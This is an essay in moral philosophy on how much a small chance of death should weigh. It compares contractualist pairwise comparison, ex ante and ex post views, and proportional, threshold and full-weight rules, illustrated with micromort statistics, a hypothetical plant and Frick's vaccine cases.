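# How Much a Tiny Chance of Death Counts Morally

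## What a complaint is, and three ways to weigh a small chance of death

The ethics of risk is the part of moral philosophy that asks when people may expose others to a chance of harm. Vaccination campaigns, air travel, bridges and chemical plants all bring benefits, but they also expose many people to a small risk of death. Governments mostly handle such risks with figures, such as deaths per million people per year and money spent per death avoided. Moral philosophers ask what a person facing a one-in-a-million chance of death can object to, and how much her objection weighs against what others would have to give up to spare her that risk. These questions apply both to everyday hazards and to disasters that could kill a large share of humanity at once, including ones that AI systems might cause.

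Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being. To weigh a small chance of death, they multiply the number of people at risk by the risk each person runs, then compare the expected deaths with the total benefit. They don't consider anyone's objection separately. Since the early 1980s, another group of philosophers has tried to start from people's objections and avoid using totals.

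### Complaints, one against one

The best-known theory of this second kind is contractualism, which the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out at length in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In Scanlon's view, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permits it. A person's complaint is her objection to a policy, and its strength depends on how much worse off the policy may leave her than an available alternative would.

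The test depends mostly on what "reasonably" means, and two restrictions give the word content. Endörfer (2025) describes both in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*. Under what is usually called the individualist restriction, a person may object only on her own behalf. She can point to what the policy does to her but cannot add that it does the same to a thousand others. Under the greater burden principle, it is unreasonable for her to reject a policy because of its burden on her if every alternative would put a much greater burden on someone else. So a reasonable person sometimes withdraws a complaint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Contractualism* contrasts this with utilitarianism, since I can withdraw an objection when I see that yours is more pressing, but it makes no sense to speak of withdrawing a pain.

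Together, the two restrictions give us pairwise comparison. We compare the strongest complaint that any one person has against each of the two options, and choose the option whose strongest complaint is weaker, without adding complaints across people.

A complaint here is one that someone could make, whether or not anyone does. Contractualists usually assign complaints to a typical person in a given position, so that one person's unusual tastes do not settle the matter. Complaints can also rest on something other than a loss. A person may object to a rule that distributes burdens by race even if a random draw would have left her just as badly off. Such complaints matter a good deal to contractualists, but their strength does not depend on the probability of dying, so they play little part in what follows.

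Scanlon's most famous example shows why contractualists refuse to add up different people's complaints. Jones has had an accident in a television station's transmitter room and is suffering extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuers can help him only by interrupting the signal for about fifteen minutes, and millions of people are watching a World Cup match. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, calls the case Transmitter Room. In Fried's (2015) version, in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, Jones will suffer for an hour if the rescuers wait until the match ends, but he will have no permanent injury.

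Suppose Jones's hour of pain counts as 1 and each viewer's annoyance counts as 0.00001. With ten million viewers, the annoyance adds up to 100, so anyone who adds up the harms must leave Jones where he is, and a bigger audience strengthens the case for leaving him. Pairwise comparison weighs Jones's 1 against a single viewer's 0.00001, so the size of the audience makes no difference. Scanlon concludes that the rescuers must help Jones now, however many people are watching, and Steuwer treats this as clear. The usual explanation is that no one suffers the total annoyance, since ten million people are each mildly annoyed while one man is in agony. John Rawls had made the general point in 1971, when he accused utilitarians of ignoring "the separateness of persons".

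Refusing to add different people's complaints together becomes a problem when the harms on both sides are equally grave. Suppose a lifeguard can reach one rock with five stranded swimmers or another with a single swimmer, but not both. Each swimmer has the same complaint, since each will drown if the lifeguard goes the other way, so pairwise comparison yields a tie. John Taurek, who made this kind of case famous in 1977, was willing to toss a coin, but most people think the lifeguard should save the five.

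Scanlon tried to reach that verdict without adding complaints together. He argued that if the lone swimmer's complaint cancels that of one of the five, the other four can object that a coin toss treats them as though they were not there. Zhang (2024) raises several objections in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, including that a weighted lottery would also make each swimmer's presence count, and that the argument gives each person in the larger group a claim of the same strength whether the group has two members or a billion. Scanlon also suggested that smaller harms may count together against a larger one only if they are serious enough to be "relevant" to it, as losing the use of one's legs is to a death but a headache is not. He did not explain what makes a harm relevant, and he later wrote that this part of the book "seemed to me least satisfactory".

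The relevance idea has since developed into a position called limited aggregation, which holds that numbers count among harms of similar gravity, but that no number of trivial harms outweighs a grave one. *On Limited Aggregation* (Tomlin 2017) traces versions of it in the work of Frances Kamm, Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve. The case against adding complaints is therefore strong when many trivial complaints face one grave complaint, and weak when there are grave complaints on both sides. A small chance of death is hard to classify as trivial or grave, because death is about as grave as harms get, yet people accept a one-in-a-million chance of it to cross a road.

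### From Jones to the people who build the towers

Jones's agony and the viewers' disappointment are both certain, but hardly any real decision involves such certainty. Tomlin and other writers on limited aggregation mostly begin with cases in which everyone knows what will happen. Lazar, in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, grants that saving one life over any number of headaches fits common sense under perfect information, but observes that our information is never perfect. Fried goes further and argues that even someone who points a loaded gun at another person's head and pulls the trigger is not certain to do harm, since the gun may misfire. If she is right, a theory that covers only certain harm applies to almost no real decisions.

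Scanlon discussed a risky counterpart to Transmitter Room, in which a broadcaster is deciding whether to build new transmission towers that will give many viewers a better picture. The project is large enough that some workers will probably suffer injuries as bad as Jones's. Scanlon thinks the broadcaster may go ahead if the builders take adequate precautions and the workers consent to the risk. He would therefore stop the broadcast to end Jones's present agony but allow towers that are expected to cause similar agony, although television viewers benefit in both cases. Scanlon explained the difference by distinguishing accidental injury from deliberate harm or a refusal to help. Fried suspects that the real difference is between known and unknown outcomes. Consent also complicates the comparison, because Jones did not consent.

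Contractualists must therefore choose between judging a policy *ex ante*, by the prospects it gives each person beforehand, and judging it *ex post*, by the outcomes people may end up with.

A tower worker's ex ante complaint is about a small chance of serious injury, while the ex post complaint is about the injury itself and belongs to whichever worker turns out to be unlucky. Planners make both judgments before they build anything, so judging ex post does not mean waiting to see who is hurt. In Fried's phrase, the person who judges ex post is "peeking ahead" to find out how things go for her. Scanlon, the founder of contractualism, favored the ex post view in 1998 but had moved to the ex ante view by 2013, so citing him does little to settle which is right.

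### Three rules

The dispute becomes easier to handle with two symbols. Let *p* be the probability that a policy kills a given person over some stated period, and let *L* be the size of the loss if it does. Three rules for weighing that person's complaint are then:

- Proportional discounting: the complaint weighs *p* × *L*.
- The threshold rule: the complaint weighs 0 if *p* is below a set level *t*, and *p* × *L* otherwise.
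- The full-weight rule: the complaint weighs *L* for any *p* above 0.

Ex ante contractualists normally use proportional discounting, on the ground that people sensibly accept small risks for modest benefits. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen (2019) gives the general version, which covers policies that might hurt a person in several ways. It multiplies each possible burden by its likelihood, then adds up the products for that person. Contractualists allow this kind of addition because the same person faces every burden in the sum.

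Someone who prefers the threshold rule agrees with all of this when the chance is at least *t*. Below *t*, she thinks the chance is too small for a sensible person to bother with, so the complaint weighs nothing. Its weight therefore jumps from zero to *t* × *L* when the chance reaches *t*. Somebody has to choose *t*, because the formula doesn't determine it.

The full-weight rule is the most extreme form of the ex post idea. It counts whoever dies as losing a whole life, however unlikely the death was beforehand.

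All three rules agree when death is certain, because *p* × *L* then equals *L*. They diverge as *p* falls. At a probability of one half, a full-weight complaint is twice as heavy as a proportional one, and at one in a million it is a million times as heavy. The choice of rule therefore matters most for small risks, which are also the risks that most public policy on safety deals with.

### A plant and ten million residents

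We can compare the rules using the example of an industrial plant that exposes 10 million residents to a risk of death this year. Each resident's individual risk, meaning her own probability of dying from this source, is 1 in 1,000,000. Expected deaths are the number of people multiplied by the average individual risk, so here there are ten. Fried uses the same figures for a flu vaccine. She warns that "one in a million for each person" and "ten deaths" can describe the same act, but philosophers often mistakenly respond to them as if they described different acts with different degrees of risk.

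The figures leave open how the deaths would fall, and there are two versions of the plant to keep apart.

In the independent version, one resident's death makes no other death more likely. Perhaps the plant gives off traces of a substance that a very small number of people cannot tolerate. About ten people die. The chance that nobody dies is 0.999999 multiplied by itself ten million times, or roughly one in 22,000, so it is almost certain that some people will die, but nobody knows who.

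In the correlated version, the plant has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of exploding and killing all 10 million residents, and otherwise it kills no one. The expected number of deaths is again ten, although the actual number will never be ten.

Steuwer draws the same contrast with two cases in which each of 40 million Californians has a 1 in 40 million chance of death, so the expected number of deaths in each case is one. In Guns, a separate randomising gun points at each Californian, and the chance that at least one person dies is 63 percent. In Gas, a cloud either turns toxic and kills everyone in the state or does nothing.

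Now suppose the authorities can remove the plant's risk completely, in one of two ways. A death counts as 1. Under option A, one worker is certain to lose a leg, which counts as 0.1. Under option B, every resident bears a small cost that counts as 0.0000001, one ten-millionth of a death. These values are stipulated to show the arithmetic and are not estimates of what a leg is worth. The plant's output is the same in every case, so its benefits cancel out. The threshold *t* is 1 in 100,000.

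| Rule | One resident's complaint against running the risk | Option A (worker's complaint: 0.1) | Option B (each resident's complaint: 0.0000001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional discounting | 0.000001 | Run the risk | Remove the risk |
| Threshold rule | 0 | Run the risk | Run the risk |
| Full-weight rule | 1 | Remove the risk | Remove the risk |

Under proportional discounting, the worker's complaint is 100,000 times as strong as any resident's, so the worker should not have to lose a leg to remove the residents' risk. In option B, the residents themselves bear the loss. Each gives up 0.0000001 to avoid an expected loss ten times as large, so nobody has reason to object. Under the threshold rule, a resident's risk is a tenth of *t* and counts for nothing, so it cannot justify even the tiny loss in option B. Under the full-weight rule, a resident's complaint is as strong as that of someone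 who dies, so it outweighs both the worker's lost leg and the tiny loss in option B.

A utilitarian would remove the risk in both cases, because ten expected deaths are far worse than one lost leg and also worse than the combined burden of option B, which is 1. The full-weight rule gives the same verdicts, but only by luck. If the town had a single resident with the same one-in-a-million risk, the rule would still require taking the worker's leg, now to prevent a millionth of an expected death. Proportional discounting may instead give small risks too little weight. If planners compare complaints pairwise, they may not take the worker's leg unless each resident's risk exceeds 1 in 10. Just below that level, they would accept nearly a million expected deaths to save one leg.

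Otsuka declines to solve this problem by using limited aggregation to pool the residents' complaints. Tomlin reports that he thinks we should not add up many low risks of death against one person's certain and serious harm. Otsuka would still sacrifice the leg in the similar cases that Steuwer discusses, because somebody is going to die in those cases and he thinks that person's complaint should count in full.

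The verdicts in the table hold for both versions of the plant, because all three formulas use only each person's own *p*, which is one in a million in both. Ex post contractualists do not usually go quite as far as the full-weight rule, and for them the two versions may well differ. Endörfer would give a victim's complaint its full weight only where harm is foreseeable, which he explains in two ways: each of *n* people faces a risk of roughly 1 in *n*, or the probability that at least one of them suffers the harm is near one. These are not quite equivalent, since in Steuwer's Guns a risk of exactly 1 in *n* produced a victim only 63 percent of the time. The independent plant meets both conditions, with ten expected deaths and a 99.995 percent chance of at least one. The correlated plant fails the second, because the chance that anybody dies is one in a million. An ex post contractualist who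 discounts for that improbability gives each resident a complaint of 0.000001, the same as under proportional discounting, although ten million lives depend on the same chance event.

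## Stating each person's chance of death

The plant example relied on one figure, a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of death for each resident this year. In a real case, planners have to produce such a figure themselves. They must decide whose chance to state, over what period and compared with what alternative, and whether the number is a frequency of past deaths or somebody's degree of belief. Any of these decisions can change the figure by a factor of ten or more, which is often enough to move a risk across a threshold.

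### Micromorts

Small probabilities are hard to compare as fractions. Howard (1983), a decision analyst at Stanford University, uses a unit called the micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death. Each resident near the plant therefore faces a risk of one micromort a year. Howard intended the unit only for small chances, up to about 1,000 micromorts. The man in his example would accept an extra micromort for a few dollars, but no sum would persuade him to play Russian roulette.

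Official statistics usually give deaths per 100,000 people a year, and multiplying by ten converts them to micromorts. The federal road safety agency's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (NHTSA, 2026) puts US road deaths at 36,640. That is about 108 micromorts per resident, using the population of about 340 million implied by the 2024 accident death rates in the National Safety Council's *Age and Cause*. It is well under half the 270 a year that *Microrisks for Medical Decision Analysis* (Howard, 1989) offered patients as a yardstick, which shows that comparison risks go out of date.

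Britain's Health and Safety Executive publishes similar rates for workers in *126 workers died in work-related incidents in 2025/26*. For a risk per act, *Understanding uncertainty* (Spiegelhalter and Pearson, 2010) quotes a 1 in 100,000 chance of death from a general anaesthetic, excluding the risk from the operation itself. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the death rate from all causes.

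| Source of risk | Micromorts | Act or period | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause, US, 2024 (age-adjusted) | 7,221 | Year (about 20 a day) | CDC |
| Accidental poisoning, including drug overdoses, US, 2024 | 223 | Year | National Safety Council |
| Falls, US, 2024 | 140 | Year | National Safety Council |
| Road traffic, US, 2025 | 108 | Year | NHTSA |
| Farming, forestry and fishing work, Britain, 2025/26 | 81 | Year | HSE |
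| All work, Britain, 2025/26 | 3.7 | Year | HSE |
| General anaesthetic (older estimate) | 10 | Operation | Spiegelhalter and Pearson |

The figure for all causes is age-adjusted, which means it is the death rate for a population with a fixed, standard mix of ages. Dividing the 3,072,039 deaths CDC counted in 2024 by the actual population gives about 9,000 micromorts instead. Both figures are correct as population averages, but neither is a healthy 30-year-old's own chance of death.

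### Whose chance

An average can differ greatly from a particular person's risk. The death rate from poisoning equals 8 micromorts a year for Americans aged 15 and 460 for those aged 43. For road deaths, CDC's *Leading Mechanisms of Unintentional Injury Death Among Youth Ages 10–19 Years* (2026) gives rates equal to 20 micromorts at ages 10 to 14 and 120 at ages 15 to 19.

Suppose exposure to the plant is uneven too. The 100,000 people who live closest run 50 micromorts a year each, and the other 9.9 million run about half a micromort each. Each group can expect about five deaths, so the total is still ten and the average one micromort. But if the threshold is 1 in 100,000, or 10 micromorts, the average resident's complaint has no weight, while a close neighbor's counts in proportion to her risk. Pairwise comparison uses the strongest complaint on each side, so the average is the wrong input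 whenever some people run much more risk than others.

Planners could instead use the risk to the most exposed person, as American agencies sometimes do. But the legal scholar Adler (2007) points out in *Why De Minimis?* that this person may differ between possible outcomes. If the wind is equally likely to carry all of the plant's fumes to either of two streets, and people on the street it reaches will face 20 micromorts, then the most exposed person's risk is 20 micromorts. But before anyone knows the wind direction, no actual resident faces more than 10. Someone who assigns complaints to real people based on their prospects beforehand should use 10.

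Even for a named person, the stated chance of death depends on which group we place him in. A British farm worker aged 62 belongs to the group of all workers, whose average risk is 3.7 micromorts a year. HSE also reports that people aged 60 and over make up 12 percent of the workforce but accounted for 40 of the 126 deaths, which implies about 10 micromorts for his age group. The figure for his industry is 81. Each figure is correct for a group he belongs to. A narrower group, such as farm workers over 60 who do the same job with the same kind of tractor, would resemble him more closely but would contain too few deaths to give a reliable rate. If we keep narrowing the group, he is eventually its only member, and the rate is either zero or one.

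A person's chance of death depends on which group they are counted in, which philosophers call the reference class problem. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* replies to the philosopher Jonathan Fuller about what a patient's "10% chance" of a stroke could mean. It follows Alan Hájek in holding that every interpretation of probability faces this problem. Contractualists face it too, because they assign complaints to a typical person in a given position, and somebody has to decide whether that position is "resident", "close neighbor" or "close neighbor with asthma".

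### Over what period

A risk of one micromort a year sounds smaller than the same risk stated over a lifetime. A resident has a 0.999999 chance of escaping death from the plant in any one year. If the yearly risk stays constant and nothing else kills her first, her chance of escaping it for 70 years is 0.999999 multiplied by itself 70 times. Her chance of dying from it is what remains:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^70 ≈ 0.00007, or about 1 in 14,300.

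With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, the plant therefore passes if planners consider the risk over one year, but over 70 years its risk is seven times the threshold. To meet the threshold over 70 years, its yearly risk could be no more than about 1 in 7 million.

For risks this small, multiplying the yearly figure by the number of years gives practically the same answer. The shortcut fails when the yearly risk is larger. A "100-year flood" is a flood level that has a 1 percent chance of being exceeded in any year. The chance of exceeding it at least once in a century is about 63 percent, not the 100 percent that multiplying gives. Over 70 years the chance is about 50 percent.

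Because people may die of other causes first, Howard multiplies each year's risk by the chance that the person is still alive when the year begins, then adds up the years. For a constant small risk, the total is close to the yearly risk times life expectancy. The CDC put American life expectancy at 79.0 years in 2024, so a newborn who spent her whole life near the plant would face a lifetime risk of about 79 micromorts, or 1 in 12,700. Someone who moved there at 60 would face a much smaller risk, so a lifetime figure needs to state the age at which exposure starts.

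The period can also be shorter than a year. NHTSA estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025, or one micromort for every 91 miles. The distance is 213 miles at Rhode Island's rate and 63 miles at New Mexico's. These figures include pedestrians and other people outside the vehicle, so they measure all deaths per mile driven, not the driver's own risk. A 20-mile trip accounts for about a fifth of a micromort, and an average American's yearly road risk is about 500 times that. If risk is stated per trip, every trip can therefore fall below a threshold that the year's total exceeds.

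The choice of period can change the conclusion under the threshold rule but makes no difference under the full-weight rule. Under proportional discounting it makes little difference, provided that planners state burdens and benefits over the same period. If a resident gives up 0.0000001 a year to avoid an expected loss of 0.000001 a year, both figures grow about seventyfold over 70 years and she still gains. But planners should compare a one-off loss, such as the worker's leg, with the risk over the plant's whole operating life.

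### Compared with what

Adler distinguishes a simple probability, which is the chance that something happens, from an incremental probability, which is the difference between two simple ones. In his example, Jim has a 0.01 chance of getting cancer if he avoids a toxin and a 0.0101 chance if he is exposed to it. The toxin's incremental risk is 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. In relative terms, the toxin raises his chance of cancer by 1 percent, but he learns little from that figure unless he knows his chance without exposure.

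By the risk that a source imposes on someone, risk assessors usually mean the increment. Adler notes a less common reading, on which it is the simple probability that the source causes that person's death. The two can differ. Suppose the plant's fumes kill a frail resident in March who would otherwise have died of heart disease in October. The plant caused her death, but her chance of dying that year would have been the same without it. The difference is greater over a whole lifetime, because everyone's chance of eventually dying is already one and no plant can raise it. An incremental lifetime risk must therefore refer to a particular cause of death, such as cancer, or to dying before some age.

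Loss of life expectancy is another way to state the harm. Howard calculated that adding 250 micromorts to every remaining year would shorten a 25-year-old man's life expectancy by 0.3 years. At that rate, one extra micromort a year would reduce it by about ten hours. The man would probably lose nothing, but he would have a very small chance of losing decades. Howard warned his audience against assuming that the lost time always comes off the end of life.

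A person's complaint against a policy depends on the increment, which is the difference between her risk under the policy and her risk under an alternative. The increment therefore varies with the alternative chosen. Suppose the new plant carries one micromort a year, the old plant it replaces carried three, and a filter would cut the new plant's risk to 0.2. The new plant adds one micromort compared with having no plant and 0.8 compared with the filtered version, but it removes two compared with the old plant. So a resident has no complaint about her safety when the new plant replaces the old one, but she may have a complaint about the missing filter.

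### Where the number comes from

Some probabilities are frequencies, such as the share of workers who died last year. Others are epistemic and measure how strongly someone believes that something will happen. The distinction matters in the independent version of the plant, where the one-in-a-million figure describes how common the intolerance is, or how confident anyone should be that a given resident has it. Each resident's body either tolerates the substance or does not, so a reliable blood test would replace the one-micromort risk assigned to each of the ten million residents with near-certain death for about ten of them and zero risk for the rest.

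Frequencies also require past cases. There are none of this plant exploding and killing ten million people, or of an AI catastrophe, so any probability for such an event is largely a degree of belief. In *Against 'Individual Risk'*, Adler argues that US agencies' limits on individual risk rely on frequencies, and that the agencies should treat risk as degree of belief instead.

Degrees of belief can come from uncertainty about the science. Suppose toxicologists are 90 percent confident that such low doses of the plant's fumes are harmless, and 10 percent confident that they expose every resident to ten micromorts a year. Each resident's risk is then 10 percent of ten micromorts, or one micromort, the same figure as before. But the residents' risks are now linked, because the same theory is true for all of them. There is a 90 percent chance that the fumes kill nobody and a 10 percent chance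 that they kill about a hundred people.

So the same chance of death for each person can mean very different prospects for the town. The table includes one more case, in which each of 1,000 neighborhoods of 10,000 people has a storage tank that may explode and kill everyone there. In all four cases, each resident faces a risk of one micromort, and the expected number of deaths is ten.

| How the plant might kill | Chance that anyone dies this year | Deaths if anyone dies |
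|---|---|---|
| A rare intolerance, independent for each resident | 99.995 percent | About 10 |
| A shared toxic effect, if the second theory is right | 10 percent | About 100 |
| Separate tanks in 1,000 neighborhoods | 1 in 1,000 | Almost always 10,000 |
| One explosion that reaches everyone | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 million |

As with the two original versions of the plant, the three rules treat all four cases alike, but an ex post contractualist may not.

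### What a stated risk must specify

A statement of risk needs to make clear:

- whose chance it is, or which group it is an average for
- the act or period it covers, with a starting age if the period is a lifetime
- the alternative that serves as the baseline
- whether it is an observed frequency or a degree of belief
- whether people would die independently or together

One of Howard's own figures needs correcting. He applied national accident statistics for 1966 to the 25-year-old man in his example, which gave the man a risk of 100 micromorts a year from falls. When Howard presented the work, an audience member, E. V. Anderson, objected that about 90 percent of deaths from falls were among people aged 65 and over. Howard agreed that a young man should use a figure that fits his own case, but warned that people who adjust the statistics for themselves may be biased, since everybody thinks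 he is a better driver than everybody else.

By Anderson's percentage, about 2,000 of the 20,066 Americans who died from falls in 1966 were under 65. If roughly nine in ten of the country's 196 million people were under 65, their average risk was about 11 micromorts. "Falls carry a risk of 100 micromorts" can then be corrected to "Based on the deaths recorded in 1966, Americans under 65 faced an average risk of about 11 micromorts from accidental falls that year, compared with a year in which nobody fell. The deaths were mostly independent of one another."

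## Discounting complaints in proportion to probability

Planners who have stated each person's chance of death can weigh the complaints by proportional discounting, which takes five steps:

1. For each option, list what each person might gain and lose.
2. Multiply each possible gain or loss by its probability.
3. Add up the results for that person. The sum is her prospect under the option.
4. Compare her prospects under two options. If one is worse for her, she has a complaint against it equal to the difference.
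5. Find the largest complaint that anyone has against each option, and choose the option whose largest complaint is smaller.

Person *i*'s prospect under option A, written V*ᵢ*(A), is the sum of each outcome's value to her times its probability. Her complaint against A, when B is available, is V*ᵢ*(B) − V*ᵢ*(A), or zero if this difference is negative.

Suppose the authorities can close the plant, and that its cheap power is worth 3 a year to each resident, on a scale where a death counts as 1,000,000. If every resident runs the same one-micromort risk, each gains 3 and loses 1, so nobody has a complaint against running the plant and everybody has a complaint of 2 against closing it.

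Now suppose exposure is uneven, and 100,000 close neighbors face 50 micromorts a year while the other 9.9 million residents face half a micromort. A filter would cut everyone's risk by four fifths and cost each resident 1. The other residents could also contribute about 0.09 each to fund a payment worth 9 to each close neighbor.

| Option | Close neighbor's prospect | Other resident's prospect | Total for the town, in deaths |
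|---|---|---|---|
| Close the plant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run it as it is | 3 − 50 = −47 | 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 | +20 |
| Run it with the filter | 3 − 1 − 10 = −8 | 3 − 1 − 0.1 = 1.9 | +18 |
| Run it with the filter and payments | −8 + 9 = 1 | 1.9 − 0.09 = 1.81 | +18 |

A close neighbor has a complaint of 47 against running the plant as it is, while nobody's complaint against closing it exceeds 2.5. Closing the plant therefore beats running it as it is, and it also beats using the filter alone. But the last option, which includes payments to the neighbors, leaves everyone better off than with no plant and beats each of the others.

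### A million children and three vaccines

Johann Frick gave the best-known argument for this way of weighing complaints in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out the argument before attacking it. A virus will kill one million children unless a health authority produces one of three vaccines:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each of them with one permanently paralyzed leg.
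- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1 percent chance of dying because the vaccine does not work. The children's fates are independent.
- Vaccine 3 leaves 999,000 children unharmed but does nothing for 1,000 others, whose genes make it useless to them. The authority knows who they are.

Vaccines 2 and 3 are each expected to leave 1,000 children dead. To compare all three, Rüger counts a life in full health as 10, a life with one paralyzed leg as 8 and death as 0. Every child's prospect is then 8 under Vaccine 1 and 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 under Vaccine 2. Under Vaccine 3 it is 10 for most children and 0 for the 1,000 who would die.

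| Choice | Largest complaint against the first | Largest complaint against the second | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine 1 or 2 | 1.99 (every child) | 0 | Vaccine 2 |
| Vaccine 1 or 3 | 2 (each of the 999,000) | 8 (each of the 1,000) | Vaccine 1 |
| Vaccine 2 or 3 | 0.01 (each of the 999,000) | 9.99 (each of the 1,000) | Vaccine 2 |

Someone who judges by outcomes would prefer Vaccine 1 to both of the others, because some child is practically certain to die under Vaccine 2 as well. Frick thinks this overlooks the difference between knowing that some child will die and knowing that a particular child will die.

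His main argument starts with a single child, Ann. If she were the only patient, and the authority cared only about her, it would give her Vaccine 2, since 9.99 is more than 8. Vaccine 2 would remain better for her unless life with a paralyzed leg were worth more than 9.99 out of 10. Choosing for a million children means making a million choices like Ann's. If Vaccine 2 is right for each child individually, it is hard to see how it could be wrong for all of them together. The authority can tell the parents of a child who dies that it chose what was best for that child, given what anyone knew, but it could not say this to anybody if it had chosen Vaccine 1.

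Rüger rejects the argument but admits to finding it "very seductive". Economists call its general principle *ex ante* Pareto: we should choose an option if it gives every person a better prospect than any other option does. The principle doesn't involve adding gains and losses across people. It gives no guidance when an option improves some people's prospects and worsens others', as with the plant's close neighbors.

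Aaron James and Rahul Kumar give reasons for discounting that extend to such conflicts. In *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, James (2012) argues that contractualists who judge by outcomes can hardly justify the risks that most public policy creates, because an objection to an early death defeats almost any competing consideration. He thinks principles should depend on what people in a given position can know when they act. A driver on her way to the store might reasonably ignore the tiny chance that she will kill someone, but an authority that writes the rules for thousands of such trips may be able to see the pattern and may have to take it into account.

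James also uses the example of ambulances, which most countries exempt from some traffic rules. The exemption slightly raises everyone's risk of dying in a collision with an ambulance. But each of us has a good chance of needing to reach a hospital quickly some day, so each can accept the exemption for her own sake, without counting the lives saved and lost.

Kumar considers air travel, which puts people who never fly at a small risk from falling debris. In a passage that Endörfer quotes, he argues that people have good reasons to want the opportunities flying provides, so there are grounds for permitting it in some form. Those under the flight path have a real objection, but he thinks a principle can meet it by requiring airlines to take due care and entitling anyone they injure to compensation.

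### Discounting without refusing to add

Critics of ex ante contractualism often treat two claims as one: that a complaint shrinks as the harm becomes less likely, and that we may not add up different people's complaints. Utilitarians accept the first and reject the second. Ex post contractualists accept the second but do not discount a harm that someone is bound to suffer.

Proportional discounting puts the worker's leg ahead of about ten residents' lives only when it is combined with the ban on adding complaints. Utilitarians discount but also add, and they remove the risk. A planner who neither discounts nor adds removes it too. Since dropping either claim can give a sensible answer here, the case doesn't show which one to give up. The objections that follow are easier to judge if we ask whether each would survive without the discount, and whether it would survive without the ban on adding.

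### When everyone has the same prospect

Fried argues that a contractualist who judges ex ante is in effect adding up costs and benefits. If each of *N* people has the same prospect *V* under an option, the total is *N* × *V*, so the option with the highest *V* also has the highest total. Vaccine 2 is better for each child (9.99 against 8) and in total (9.99 million against 8 million). Fried allows that the match between ex ante judgment and adding up is only rough, and that it depends on people having a plausible range of attitudes to risk and on dangers and benefits falling evenly across them.

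The uneven plant does not meet that last condition. Adding up the figures favors running the plant as it is, for a total of +20. Comparing complaints one against one favors the filter and the payments, because without them the close neighbors would bear a large loss for other people's cheap power. James explicitly states a similar condition, that officials may use a rule that adds up costs and benefits only if nobody has a reasonable complaint about her own risk. It is not enough that people in general can expect to gain.

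Fried accepts that a rule sensitive to the spread of risks can give different results from adding them up, and she thinks the difference is desirable. She doubts that it matters often, since with bodily harm we usually don't know who runs more risk than others or can't act on that knowledge. That seems too pessimistic, because planners usually know who lives next to a plant and who works in it.

Her objection is correct for evenly spread risks, but it is unclear how serious it is. When one option gives everybody the best prospect, a ban on adding up people's complaints protects nobody. The objection also does not count against discounting, because a utilitarian who raises it discounts risks in exactly the same way.

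### Victims we can identify

Rüger's main objection is that the rule makes too much depend on whether we know who the victims are. In his variation on Vaccine 3, doctors have tested all million children and found that the vaccine will fail exactly 1,000 of them, but a computer failure has left no way to match the results to the children. Each child now has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being among the victims, so her prospect is 9.99 and the vaccine beats Vaccine 1. When the victims' names were known, the same vaccine lost to Vaccine 1, although the same number of children would die for the same reason.

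Frick cannot easily avoid this result. He treats probability as a degree of belief, and he would permit such a vaccine if finding the victims were possible but very expensive. Rüger imagines the authority choosing a vaccine without knowing the names and then recovering the records before the first injection. The authority could switch to an equally good vaccine that would fail 1,000 other children whose names it does not know, but Rüger thinks switching would only be a second lottery that favored the first group over the second for no reason.

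In his harshest case, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. One box is made of ordinary glass, and we can see that Zeta is inside it. We must choose whether the villain shoots at her box, which will kill her, or at the other 25. If we refuse to choose, he will kill everyone. The other boxes have heavier glass that will stop the bullets, but flying debris will disfigure the people inside for life, leaving each at 9.5 out of 10. Contractualists of both kinds save Zeta because her complaint is far stronger than anyone else's.

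Now suppose the boxes are opaque, so nobody knows who is in the weak one. If the villain shoots at the weak box, each hostage has 25 chances in 26 of escaping unharmed, which gives each a prospect of 9.62. If he shoots at the other boxes, each hostage's prospect is 9.52. Every hostage would therefore do better to ask him to shoot at the weak box, and a contractualist who discounts complaints by their probability must agree to let one person die to spare 25 people a lesser injury.

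The rule's verdict depends on the number of hostages. With 21 boxes the two prospects are equal, and with fewer the rule protects the person in the weak box, although nobody's possible injuries have changed. Rüger considers this the kind of adding that contractualists set out to avoid. Frick calls it "counting the numbers without aggregating" and can defend it in the same way as Vaccine 2, since each hostage would choose it for herself. I find it hard to see how anyone could accept that reasoning for Ann but reject it for the hostages.

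One could reply that the hostages do not have equal chances, because somebody is already in the weak box. Steuwer could give this reply because he discounts complaints by objective risk, but Frick could not, because he discounts them by degrees of belief.

Only someone who both discounts complaints in proportion to probability and refuses to add them together gives different answers for the clear and opaque boxes. A utilitarian lets the villain shoot at the weak box in both versions, because 25 losses of 0.5 come to 12.5, more than Zeta's loss of 10. An ex post contractualist saves the person in the weak box in both versions.

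Frick thinks some priority for identified people is justified. His chapter *Treatment versus prevention in the fight against HIV/AIDS* takes up a dispute over whether to pay for drugs for people who already have AIDS when prevention could save more lives. In one of his examples, Jones is trapped in a mine. For the cost of rescuing him, the owners could cut the risk of a fatal accident for each of 100 other miners from 3 percent to 1 percent, and so expect to save two lives. Frick reasons that Jones, who faces certain death, has a stronger claim than any one miner whose risk would fall by two percentage points. He does not add the miners' claims together, so he concludes that the owners should rescue Jones.

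Rüger replies that this argument favors Jones because he has the strongest claim, and that it doesn't depend on his being identified. In the opaque boxes, all the hostages have equal claims, so the argument cannot explain why Zeta matters more once we can see her. He seems right. Someone who discounts favors people whose risk is large, and learning a name matters only because it concentrates the whole risk on one person.

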